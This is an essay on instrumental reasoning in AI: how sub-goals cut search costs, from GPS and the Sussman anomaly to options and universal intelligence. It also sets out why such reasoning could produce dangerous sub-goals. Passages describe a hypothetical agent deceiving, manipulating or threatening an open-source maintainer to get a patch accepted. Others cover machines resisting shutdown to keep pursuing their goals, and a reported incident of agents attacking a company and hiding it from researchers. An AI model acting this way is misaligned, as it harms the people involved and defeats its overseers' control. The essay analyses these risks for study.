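# Instrumental reasoning in general intelligence, and how it produces dangerous sub-goals

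## Goals, means and sub-goals

Instrumental reasoning, or means-end reasoning, is choosing actions and intermediate goals by how much they contribute to a further goal. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Many artificial intelligence researchers think the ability to set intermediate goals is central to general intelligence, by which they mean the ability to achieve many different goals in many different environments. Many also worry that the same ability could lead an AI system to use harmful means, such as deceiving or threatening somebody, to reach a goal that nobody would object to. They worry this could happen even without a malicious user or a malfunction. Whether they are right depends partly on distinctions that people blur when they talk about "wanting" something.

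### Wanting a thing and wanting what it brings

A final goal is what an agent is trying to achieve for its own sake, or because somebody set it as the task. A sub-goal (or instrumental goal) is a state the agent aims at because it helps to reach a further goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of airplane passengers, who all have tickets because they want to be somewhere else and expect the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets, and if the trip were cancelled, they would no longer want them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with tax returns, which many people file though hardly anyone has an urge to.

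Sub-goals are therefore provisional, and Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change them routinely as it learns more. A chess program will defend its pawns for most of a game, and a spectator might conclude that it values pawns for their own sake. But the program will give a pawn away when doing so leads to checkmate. (The pawns are also Arbital's example.) So an agent's behaviour over a limited period can be a poor guide to its final goals.

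The line between ends and means is also not always clear. Information is useful for nearly everything, and an ideal reasoner would seek it only for its uses. Natural selection favored curiosity in humans because knowledge is useful, but people came to want knowledge for its own sake, even when they never use it.

A plan is an ordered set of actions and sub-goals that an agent expects to lead to the final goal. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), defined an intelligent system in nearly those words, and added that he did not care whether engineers built it from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. In 2026 the agent under discussion is usually a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it) that has access to tools such as a web browser or a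 command line and works through many steps by itself. An agent in this sense need not have feelings. Omohundro called certain tendencies of such systems "drives", and Bostrom objected to the word because it suggests a felt urge of the kind people resist by willpower.

For an idealised agent the whole business of choosing fits on one line. Let π stand for a plan and let U be the agent's utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score according to the final goal. The expectation E averages that score over the outcomes the agent thinks possible, weighting each by its probability under the plan. The agent then picks

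$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi\,]$$

that is, the plan with the highest expected score. Arbital uses this rule to show that sub-goals do not need a place of their own in an agent's makeup. U scores outcomes and mentions no tickets. Tickets turn up in the winning plan because plans without them score badly. No real system works through every possible plan in this way, and a language model certainly does not. How closely its behaviour resembles the rule is an open question, and a good deal hangs on the answer.

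### A fix for a public project

Suppose a woman's program keeps crashing because of a bug in free software that many other programs also use. Anyone may read the software's code and propose a change, but a maintainer, who looks after the software as a volunteer, decides which changes to accept. The woman asks an AI agent to get a fix accepted.

The agent's final goal is for the project to contain the fix, and it is sensible to plan backwards from there. The maintainer has to approve the change, and he will look at it only if it passes the project's automatic tests. To pass the tests, the agent must write a working fix, and to do that it must find the cause of the crash. Each of these steps is a sub-goal that splits further. For example, finding the cause requires reproducing the crash, which requires installing the right versions of the software.

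The steps up to the tests all concern code, but approval is another person's decision, and the agent can get it in more than one way. It can do good work by keeping the change small, explaining it clearly, answering objections and rewriting what the maintainer dislikes. Or it can use pressure. It could complain about the bug from accounts opened under invented names. This is deception, which means causing a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. It could also send messages that play on the maintainer's guilt about neglected users, timed for when he is tired. That would be manipulation, which means steering somebody's choices by means that bypass or exploit his judgment. Or it could find an old quarrel of his and threaten to publish it.

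Let U be 1 if the fix goes in and 0 if it does not, so that the expected score is the probability of acceptance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that good work alone has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and good work with a threat added has an 80 per cent chance. The rule above then selects the threat, without any hostility to the maintainer, who does not appear in U. A penalty of more than 0.2 for threatening people would reverse the choice, but somebody has to think of it and add it, and the agent could still invent complainers. The danger is greatest when the maintainer has good reasons to refuse the change, because honest work may then have almost no chance and even weak pressure looks useful by comparison.

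A second gap is that the agent treats acceptance of the fix as a final goal, while the woman who asked for it sees acceptance only as a means to stop her program from crashing. If she had known that a volunteer would be frightened as a result, she would probably have dropped the request and lived with the bug. She can judge when to give up the request because she has reasons for it, and the agent may have none.

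### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting trouble from instrumental reasoning runs as follows.

1. Solving hard and varied problems requires setting sub-goals.
2. An agent chooses its sub-goals for their usefulness to the goal.
3. Some useful sub-goals harm people.
4. A more capable agent finds more of these harmful sub-goals and is able to carry out more of them.

If all four hold, then greater general ability brings greater danger unless somebody does something to prevent it. People dispute every step.

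For some writers, step 1 is largely true by definition. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so an intelligent agent that sets no sub-goals would be close to a contradiction. Someone who uses the word differently, say for the ability to give good answers to a wide range of questions, can accept that a system with this ability is intelligent and still ask whether it has sub-goals at all. The system might answer many of them by recognising problems that resemble ones it has met before.

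Much of the argument depends on agents choosing sub-goals only for their usefulness, but step 2 leaves out the word "only". An agent that chooses sub-goals for their usefulness but also refuses to threaten anybody satisfies step 2 as written, and it would not threaten the maintainer. The proponents mostly know this. Arbital presents its claims about useful strategies as claims about what happens by default, and allows that engineers could deliberately build an exception. It is also doubtful whether usefulness explains the behaviour of present systems. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, mentions the suggestion that models may imitate those plots. An agent that threatened the maintainer for that reason might do so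 even when the threat didn't help it achieve its goal.

Few people deny that step 3 is possible, but the argument also needs the harmful sub-goal to be better for the agent than the harmless ones. Arbital illustrates how a helpful step can fail this test. A traveller could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 ticket, and that would be better than staying at home, but she won't buy it if another seller charges $400. Threatening a volunteer may likewise be worse than the alternatives, because he may publish the threat or ban the agent from the project, and the fix would then fail. A critic can accept that pressure sometimes works and still hold that an agent which reasons correctly will seldom find it worthwhile. The reply is that this depends on the chance of getting caught, which will not always be high.

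Step 4 is difficult because ability grows in several directions at once. A more capable agent can think of more ways to press the maintainer, but it can also write a better fix, which gives it less need to press him. It can also better understand that the woman who sent it would be appalled by such pressure. Understanding her wishes may not lead it to act on them, because what a system can do (its capability) is different from what it tends to do when it has a choice (its propensity). Step 4 appears to be a claim about capability alone.

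### From Wiener to Hinton

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this worry in 1960, long before the systems it now concerns existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* starts from the checkers programs of his day, which adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener concluded that the designer of a learning machine loses sight of many of the stages by which it reaches its decisions, and of "the real tactical intentions of many of its operations". He imagined a bottle factory, told to maximise production, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine that learns to wage nuclear war from a war game with badly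 chosen rules, and wins on points even though the country is destroyed.

In his best-known sentence, Wiener told people to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His advice was about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anybody to step in. He did not write about sub-goals. In the bottle factory, the goal itself is wrong. He came closest to describing a harmful means when he retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man makes a harmless wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work.

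Nearly half a century later, Omohundro (2008) focused on the means in *The Basic AI Drives*. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do things like protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteract the tendency, and so disputes the idea that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". His usual example was a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it cannot play chess when it is off. Bostrom gave this tendency its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and paired it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell combined this argument with Wiener's. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch the coffee otherwise. Russell proposed building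 machines that remain uncertain about what people want, rather than machines with a fixed purpose that somebody may have got wrong.

Reactions to the theory were sharply divided. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the chess robot example, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. The title of a Utrecht University blog post, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), suggests that one group of academics was sceptical. Part of the trouble was the lack of observed examples. Even Arbital, which is sympathetic to the theory, stated that the learning algorithms of 2016 did not seem advanced enough to show the predicted behaviour.

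Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems would quickly develop the sub-goals of staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the warning in a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, saying that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he cited an incident that July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, while working on a test of their hacking skills, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and hid what they were doing from the researchers. His reasoning closely resembles Omohundro's, but he made a concession that bears on step 4. He said that a really smart system given the task of reducing carbon dioxide might work out that nobody meant it to get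 rid of people.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, discussed the incident with Mounk and still called the danger to human survival "a made-up risk", on a par with hostile aliens landing. He was disputing the risk of extinction, which goes far beyond the four steps. An agent that bullies a volunteer into accepting a patch would already bear those out. Hinton says critics wrongly take him to be predicting the end of humanity. In an October 2026 interview, quoted by Common Dreams in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he answered that he means to convey a serious possibility, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

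## How sub-goals make hard problems solvable

The four-step argument begins with the claim that solving hard and varied problems requires setting sub-goals. The case for this claim is largely arithmetic, and researchers made it in the early years of artificial intelligence, when the machines proved theorems and solved puzzles.

### Counting the sequences

Suppose an agent has b choices at every step and its goal lies d steps away. Every choice leads to b further choices, so the number of possible action sequences is

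$$b^{d}$$

With 10 choices at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take eleven and a half days to check them all. One more step would raise that to nearly four months, and two more steps to more than three years. A computer ten times faster could search only one more step in the same time. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) put the number of move choices in chess at about 10<sup>120</sup>. He added that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search them.

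Now suppose the agent knows k evenly spaced places that it has to pass through on the way. These waypoints are sub-goals. They cut the journey into k + 1 stretches, and the agent can search each stretch separately, which leaves

$$(k+1)\,b^{\,d/(k+1)}$$

sequences to check. Three waypoints turn the twelve steps into four stretches of three steps. Each stretch has 1,000 sequences, so there are 4,000 in all, and the same computer finishes in four thousandths of a second. The agent saves so much because it now adds where it used to multiply. Without waypoints, it has to consider every way of making the first three moves in combination with every way of making the other nine.

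Minsky gave the example of a search with 20 steps and 10 choices at each step, in which four sub-goals reduce the number of trials from 10<sup>20</sup> to 50,000. He thought that even "a relatively enormous effort" to find such sub-goals would be worthwhile. If a planner tried a million wrong sets of sub-goals before finding a good one, and each failure took the full 50,000 trials, the search without sub-goals would still take about two billion times as many trials.

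The formula depends on good waypoints. They must lie on a route to the goal, and the agent must be able to reach each one from the one before. The agent must also arrive at each waypoint in a way that leaves it able to go on to the next. How the agent arrives doesn't matter if the waypoint specifies the entire situation, as a complete chess position does, but most sub-goals specify only part of it. For example, a traveller can achieve the sub-goal of being at the airport by nine but have left her passport at home. Spacing also matters, because if the three waypoints came after the first, second and third steps, the remaining nine steps would still have a billion possible sequences.

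Finding the right waypoints is harder, and guessing them blindly saves no trials. Suppose that in the twelve-step problem every sequence leads to a different place and only one reaches the goal. After nine steps the agent could be in any of a billion places, only one of which leads to the goal. Testing each place means searching the last three steps, which takes 1,000 trials, so testing them all takes a trillion trials, as many as before. Sub-goals help an agent only if it already knows something about the problem or can learn it with little effort.

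If the agent can always find a waypoint three steps ahead, doubling the distance only doubles the work, from 4,000 sequences for 12 steps to 8,000 for 24. Montgomery and Durfee, in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit Richard Korf (1987) and Craig Knoblock (1991) with the general result that planning in outline before filling in the details can reduce search from exponential to linear growth. The result needs strong assumptions, which Knoblock acknowledged in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* would be difficult to guarantee in general. He then tested the method on problems that did not strictly meet them, and presented the results in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* as evidence that it works.

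### Means-ends analysis

One way to find sub-goals is means-ends analysis, which looks at what is missing between the current state and the goal. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built this method into the General Problem Solver (GPS), which *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes.

1. Compare the present state with the goal, and stop if they are the same.
2. Pick a difference between them, starting with the most important.
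3. Pick an operator (an action the program knows) that reduces this kind of difference.
4. Apply the operator if its preconditions hold. If they do not, make the unmet preconditions a new sub-goal and run the whole procedure on that first.
5. Go back to the comparison.

GPS has a table that pairs each kind of difference with operators that reduce it. Minsky illustrates this with a logic problem in which GPS must turn "S and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". S is on the wrong side, so GPS looks up changes of position and finds a rule for swapping the two sides. It then finds an "if" where the goal has an "or", and looks up a rule for rewriting one as the other, which gives "(P or Q) and S". Swapping P and Q completes the proof. Minsky observes that the method's success depends on how specific the table is, so the knowledge that makes the sub-goals useful comes from whoever fills in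 the table.

The Tower of Hanoi depends on step 4, which the logic problem hardly needs. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C. Its smallest interesting version has three disks, stacked on A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to C, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

GPS works on the large disk first if its designers have ranked differences by disk size. The large disk is on A and should be on C. Moving it there would remove the difference, but this operator requires that nothing is on top of the disk and no smaller disk is on C. Both conditions hold only when the other two disks are on B, so getting them there becomes a sub-goal. The most important difference is now the position of the medium disk. It cannot go to B while the small disk is on top of it or on B, so the small disk has to go to C. Moving the small disk is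 a sub-goal of a sub-goal, and GPS can do it immediately.

The program therefore moves the small disk to C, the medium disk to B, and the small disk from C to B. This frees the large disk, which the program moves to C. GPS compares again and finds the medium disk on B, with the small disk on top of it. It moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C, and the small disk to C. The solution takes seven moves, the minimum possible.

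Without sub-goals, a program would have up to 1,458 legal sequences of seven moves to look through to find the one that solves the puzzle. Many of these sequences pass through the same positions, however. Three disks can be arranged on three pegs in only 27 ways, so a search that remembers where it has been can visit each position just once. In *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, Knoblock found that sub-goals exponentially reduced the search compared with breadth-first search, which works outwards from the start and explores the whole space. But he concluded that the benefit depends largely on how much of the space a search would otherwise have explored.

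The order in which GPS works on the differences also matters. Its first move puts the small disk on C, where it will eventually belong, but two moves later GPS takes it off again. If the program had made the small disk its first sub-goal and then never moved it again, the large disk could not have reached C. GPS also needs a way to avoid sub-goals that lead nowhere. In a sample run in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, the program rejects one sub-goal because it is "No easier than" an earlier one.

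### When one sub-goal undoes another

The computer scientist Gerald Sussman described a three-block problem that a planner can't solve if it works on its sub-goals one after the other. Block C sits on block A, and A and B sit on the table. The planner may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. It has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, and it treats "A on B" and "B on C" as separate sub-goals.

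If the planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it begins with "B on C", it can do that in one move, but A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take B off C to get A out.

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. The solution takes only three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The planner has to start on "A on B" by clearing A, put B on C, and then return to finish the first sub-goal. Both sub-goals are correct and reachable, but the planner's way of achieving either one blocks the other.

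A planner that pursues a sub-goal in isolation ignores the rest of the plan. When it considers only "A on B", it treats every way of getting A onto B as equally good. In the blocks problem, the planner at least discovers the damage, because another of its own sub-goals no longer holds. If it had taken apart somebody else's tower, which the goal did not mention, it would have found nothing to repair. The agent that has to get a fix into a public project would likewise find nothing to repair if it disturbed the maintainer's peace of mind, because its goal does not mention that either.

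Sussman's program HACKER initially treated sub-goals as independent and ran debugging routines when they interfered. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, describes a simpler solution to the blocks problem. The planner adds the sub-goal of having the bottom block on the table, achieves that first and then builds upwards. The conflict came from the original choice of sub-goals, so with this addition the planner never has to undo anything.

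Rubik's Cube is much harder to break into sub-goals. Korf calls a set of sub-goals serializable if an agent can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one that it has already achieved. The sub-goals in the Tower of Hanoi are serializable if the agent places the disks from largest to smallest. When the sub-goals are to put each small piece of the cube in place, all the published solutions disturb finished pieces in order to place the others. Searching without sub-goals would take too long, since the cube has about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements and a computer making a million twists a second would need 700,000 years on average.

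Even telling whether one is making progress is hard. Korf tested four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place, on a smaller cube with two pieces along each edge. This cube has 3,674,160 arrangements, few enough for a computer to calculate how far each one is from the solution. None of the measures correlated positively with the real distance, and the arrangements that scored closest to the solved cube were further from it than the average arrangement. An agent could in principle adopt the sub-goal of getting one move closer and repeat it until the cube was solved, but it could recognise a closer position only by doing the exhaustive search that the sub-goal was meant to avoid.

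He got around this with the macro-operator, or macro, a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb finished pieces along the way but ends with all of them back in place and one more piece solved. The program finds every macro it needs in a single search that starts from the solved cube. This search takes roughly as long as solving one scrambled cube without macros, and afterwards the program can solve any scrambled cube one piece at a time. The solutions are longer than necessary, at worst the length of the shortest solution multiplied by the number of sub-goals.

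The same trade-off applies to later planning systems. *Temporal Planning using Subgoal Partitioning and Resolution* describes a planner that solves small groups of sub-goals separately and then resolves the constraints that connect them. On two standard test problems, one of them about airport traffic, smaller groups reduced solution time exponentially. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, start from the observation that in many standard test problems, a simple search can achieve a single-fact goal in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. They noted that there was no good explanation for why this is true of so many problems. The search arithmetic doesn't explain it, because it gives only the saving from a good division and not how often problems have one.

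### Sub-goals that an agent learns

A macro suits a puzzle in which nothing unexpected happens. An agent in a less orderly world needs skills that respond to what it meets. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published what became a standard way of describing such skills in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when a higher score follows it. They called a skill of this kind an option, and defined it by three things:

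- a set of states in which the agent can start the option;
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions while the option is running;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

"Walk to the door" could be an option. A person can start it anywhere in the room, and it ends when she reaches the door. The policy takes her around the furniture, even if a chair has moved since yesterday. She can then plan a route through a building door by door, without planning each footstep. Sutton and his co-authors showed this effect on a simulated agent in four connected rooms. Information about the goal spread through the agent's calculations one square at a time when it planned with single steps, and one room at a time when it planned with options for walking to the doorways.

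An agent can also learn the policy inside an option. The designer gives it a separate score for reaching the doorway, and the agent practises until it does that well. It can then reuse the skill on the way to many different goals. But the score doesn't depend on what happens after the agent reaches the doorway, so the skill has the same weakness as the sub-goal "A on B".

Sutton, Precup and Singh had a partial remedy, which was to let the agent break off. Let Q(s, o) be the total future score that the agent expects if it is in state s and carries on with option o, and let V(s) be what it expects if it chooses again in that state. The agent interrupts the option when

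$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

They proved that, if these values are accurate, an agent that interrupts itself in this way does at least as well as one that always finishes what it starts. Both quantities cover everything that follows, including what happens after the doorway, so comparing them makes the agent's decision depend on the rest of the plan again. The comparison still leaves out anything that doesn't affect the score.

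In the four rooms, the researchers picked the doorways as subtasks themselves. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) study how people find subtasks like these, and write that getting a machine to find good ones remains a challenging problem.

### How people divide a task

Psychologists took up means-ends analysis early. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, suggested that Newell and Simon's account of it could describe the structure of human cognition in general. Correa and colleagues asked the narrower question of which sub-goals people choose.

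Their example is somebody who leaves work and has to post a letter. She rarely goes straight from her workplace to the post office, so she has to plan a route, but she knows the way to a café in between, and from there the rest is easy to work out. Going by the café may take a little longer on foot and save a good deal of thought. Correa and colleagues propose that people choose sub-goals by weighing these two costs. If the person is at s and considers the sub-goal z, the value of planning her way there is

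$$R_{\mathrm{Alg}}(s,z)=\sum_{\pi,t}P_{\mathrm{Alg}}(\pi,t\mid s,z)\,[\,R(\pi)-t\,]$$

Here Alg is the method she uses to search for a route, and P is the probability that this method produces the plan π after running for time t. R(π) is minus the length of the route, so long routes and long deliberation both lower the value. For a trip to a final goal g, the best choice of sub-goals then has the value

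$$V_g(s)=\max_{z}\{R_{\mathrm{Alg}}(s,z)+V_g(z)\}$$

where z can be any of the available sub-goals or g itself, and the value of being at g is zero. The last term covers the rest of the trip from z onwards. An ideal planner of this kind therefore never judges a sub-goal in isolation.

Whether a sub-goal helps depends on the search method. In simulations on a small grid, Correa and colleagues found that a sub-goal halfway along the route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the halfway point. They also concede that finding the best set of sub-goals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task itself. In their theory, people keep one set of sub-goals for all the trips they might make in an environment. The researchers suggest that people learn good sub-goals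 over time or rely on a rule of thumb.

To test the theory, the researchers recruited people online and had them find their way around networks of eight locations, each marked by an icon. They used 30 networks, a larger and more varied set than in earlier experiments. The icons sat at random positions on a circle, so distances on the screen gave no clue to the route. Participants could study the full map between trips, but during a trip they saw only the connections from their present location. Each person made 30 longer trips, with short trips in between that sent them to less visited locations. The short trips helped the researchers tell whether somebody chose a location because it was well placed or just because it was familiar.

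The participants then answered questions about ten trips, naming a location they would visit along the way and, in a separate round, a location they would set as a sub-goal. At the end they chose one location they would like to be able to teleport to if they did the task again. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis covers the 806 whose routes had been reasonably efficient.

Among the theories that derive sub-goals from a general principle, the one based on how much computation planning takes predicted the answers best, as long as it assumed a search method that tries short routes before longer ones. It did better than two rivals, one in which people look for the most compact description of good routes and one in which they infer how the environment divides into regions. But a rule of thumb, choosing the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other locations,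 did better still on all three kinds of question. In simulations on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations, this rule tended to favour the same sub-goals as the successful version of the theory, so people may be using something like it as a substitute that takes less computation. They can hardly be following it exactly, because that would require working out the shortest route between every pair of locations. Correa and colleagues leave open how people estimate it.

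The sub-goals people named were only modestly related to the routes they took. When a trip had several equally short routes, the one a participant took matched the sub-goal they later named in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent for a random choice among those routes. People who named sub-goals more often also took shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29), but this may be because the people who understood the network best did both. Because the instructions told participants that setting sub-goals might help, the experiment is better evidence about which sub-goals people choose than about how often they set any without prompting.

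The teleportation question did not mention a particular trip, and answers to it were less consistent from person to person than answers to the other questions. Even so, people tended to choose locations that lie on many routes, which are useful for a wide range of destinations. *Learning to Decompose*, a follow-up on artificial neural networks, reports that similar preferences also emerge in networks that learn to navigate graphs.

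## Whether general intelligence depends on instrumental reasoning

Sub-goals greatly reduce the search needed to solve a problem, but a skill can be useful without being essential to general intelligence. A good memory also helps with most problems, and nobody argues from this that a machine with a good memory will threaten people. The stronger claim about instrumental reasoning is that a system can't be generally intelligent without it, so developers couldn't leave it out. Bostrom's definition of intelligence already mentions means and ends, so a fair test of this claim needs one that doesn't.

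### A definition with a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that experts had given of human intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π, which stood for a plan earlier on, is now the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history so far and returns the next action.
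- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward (a number).
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, which adds up its expected rewards in all the environments after weighting each by 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>.

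The reward takes the place of a goal. In one environment it comes from winning a game and in another from solving a puzzle, and the agent has to learn from experience what produces it.

The weights favour simple environments, since each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Somebody who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way. A different choice of weights could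 change the order in which the same agents rank.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and mostly repeats them scores higher, because it gets some reward in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. On each turn the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb up for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. Rewards halve each turn, but climbing and sliding still yields more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Being at the top is a sub-goal, since it brings no reward by itself. They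 conclude that the agent with more foresight will in general score higher, but that no fixed amount of foresight is enough. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

By this definition, general intelligence therefore includes far-sighted behaviour, however the agent produces it. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table with the right action for every possible history would count as highly intelligent. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future in every environment that fits its experience. AIXI reasons from means to ends at every step, but it never has to divide a search into smaller parts because it has unlimited computing power. Real computers can't run AIXI. They need sub-goals because they can't search everything, and the formula doesn't account for this limit. The formula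 is therefore good support for the view that foresight is central to intelligence, but weaker support for the view that sub-goals are.

### What different tasks have in common

Some critics told Legg and Hutter that the "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. According to these theorems, every method has the same average success if all conceivable tasks count equally. Legg and Hutter replied that their formula gives tasks different weights.

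In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tailcalled (2022) treats the theorems as a clue to what general intelligence is. The post uses the example of a school test with questions such as 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. Doing the arithmetic earns points on an ordinary test, but it would lose just as many on a conceivable test that takes away a point for every correct answer. People learn arithmetic anyway because they meet the ordinary kind of test far more often.

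General methods can exist, then, only because the tasks that really occur have parts in common. If every goal needed a method of its own, there would be no such thing as general intelligence. Being generally intelligent amounts to being good at the sub-tasks that keep coming up, and getting hold of money, information and influence comes up in a great many plans. tailcalled infers that almost any highly capable system will be good at getting them. People will also want it to be, since a program that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. A commenter called leogao agreed, and added that the danger of such systems does not come from any particular fault or component, because the wanted and unwanted behaviour come from the same kind of thinking. (A designer might still limit how much influence a system seeks.)

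The step from common sub-tasks to influence is rather hasty. tailcalled also counts multiplying large matrices as a common sub-task, since so many AI programs do it. A system might owe its breadth to such operations, or to skills like recognising images, and have little ability to influence people. How good a system becomes at gaining influence presumably depends on how often its tasks require it.

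Logan Zoellner objected in the comments that general intelligence comes from the simplicity of the world. He gave the example of a program that has to play Go and factor large numbers. He saw no sub-goals that the two tasks share, and a program on an idealised computer has no resources to acquire. He argued that a method that assumes the world is simple, as AIXI does, would still beat one that samples every possible algorithm to find the best.

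tailcalled answered that the best program for that job would check which task it had and then run a separate method for each. The theory predicts as much for tasks that share so little. Within Go there is a great deal to share, since every game starts from the same empty board and certain patterns of capture recur from game to game. And both tasks need computing power.

The two explanations are closer than they seem in the exchange, because a world with simple regularities keeps producing similar situations, so its tasks will have parts in common. Zoellner's example shows that an agent could be good at varied problems in a setting with no money or influence to gain, but not that it could do without instrumental reasoning, since a Go player still has to choose moves now for the sake of later positions. The objection therefore weakens the link between intelligence and gathering resources but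 barely affects the link between intelligence and planning.

### From a chess move to a carton of milk

A chess program that searches many moves ahead already chooses means to an end, but only on the board. A person can do this across different fields. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of someone who makes a chess move that wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which takes her to the supermarket to get milk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this cross-domain consequentialism, or choosing actions for their predicted consequences even when those consequences lie in a different field. He considers it one of the critical aspects of human intelligence.

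Each step in the chain takes different knowledge. A person could know about chess, tournaments, car rental and the local roads without ever combining them into a plan. To do that, she has to predict what each step will lead to, and she may well work backwards from the milk. On this view, instrumental reasoning differs from chess or driving because it lets a person use one for the sake of the other.

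Instrumental reasoning also leads an agent into fields its user never had in mind. In the example of the software fix, an agent that could reason only about code would never consider the maintainer's old quarrel.

The milk example does not fully support the central claim, because it describes something people do and does not prove that a machine must do the same to be equally capable. Arbital itself lists systems that reach goals without predicting anything.

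### Skill without foresight

A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may just repeat the movements that won last time, with no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. A rat that has learned a maze can repeat the turns that led to food. Natural selection has no mind, yet it has produced spiders whose webs look planned to catch flies. These systems behave as if they chose means for their ends, and this works as long as the world stays the same. When people began to use birth control, natural selection did not immediately adjust, although a designer who wanted people to reproduce would have noticed at once.

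Much human skill looks like the rat's. An experienced driver changes gear without working out why. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that all intelligent behaviour could arise from a creature's reactions to what it perceives, with no internal model of the world. He said the world is its own best model. If he was right, a large enough collection of good reactions would amount to general intelligence, even without foresight.

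Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) looked for a mathematical answer in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

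The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anybody who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can calculate P with an error of at most

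$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

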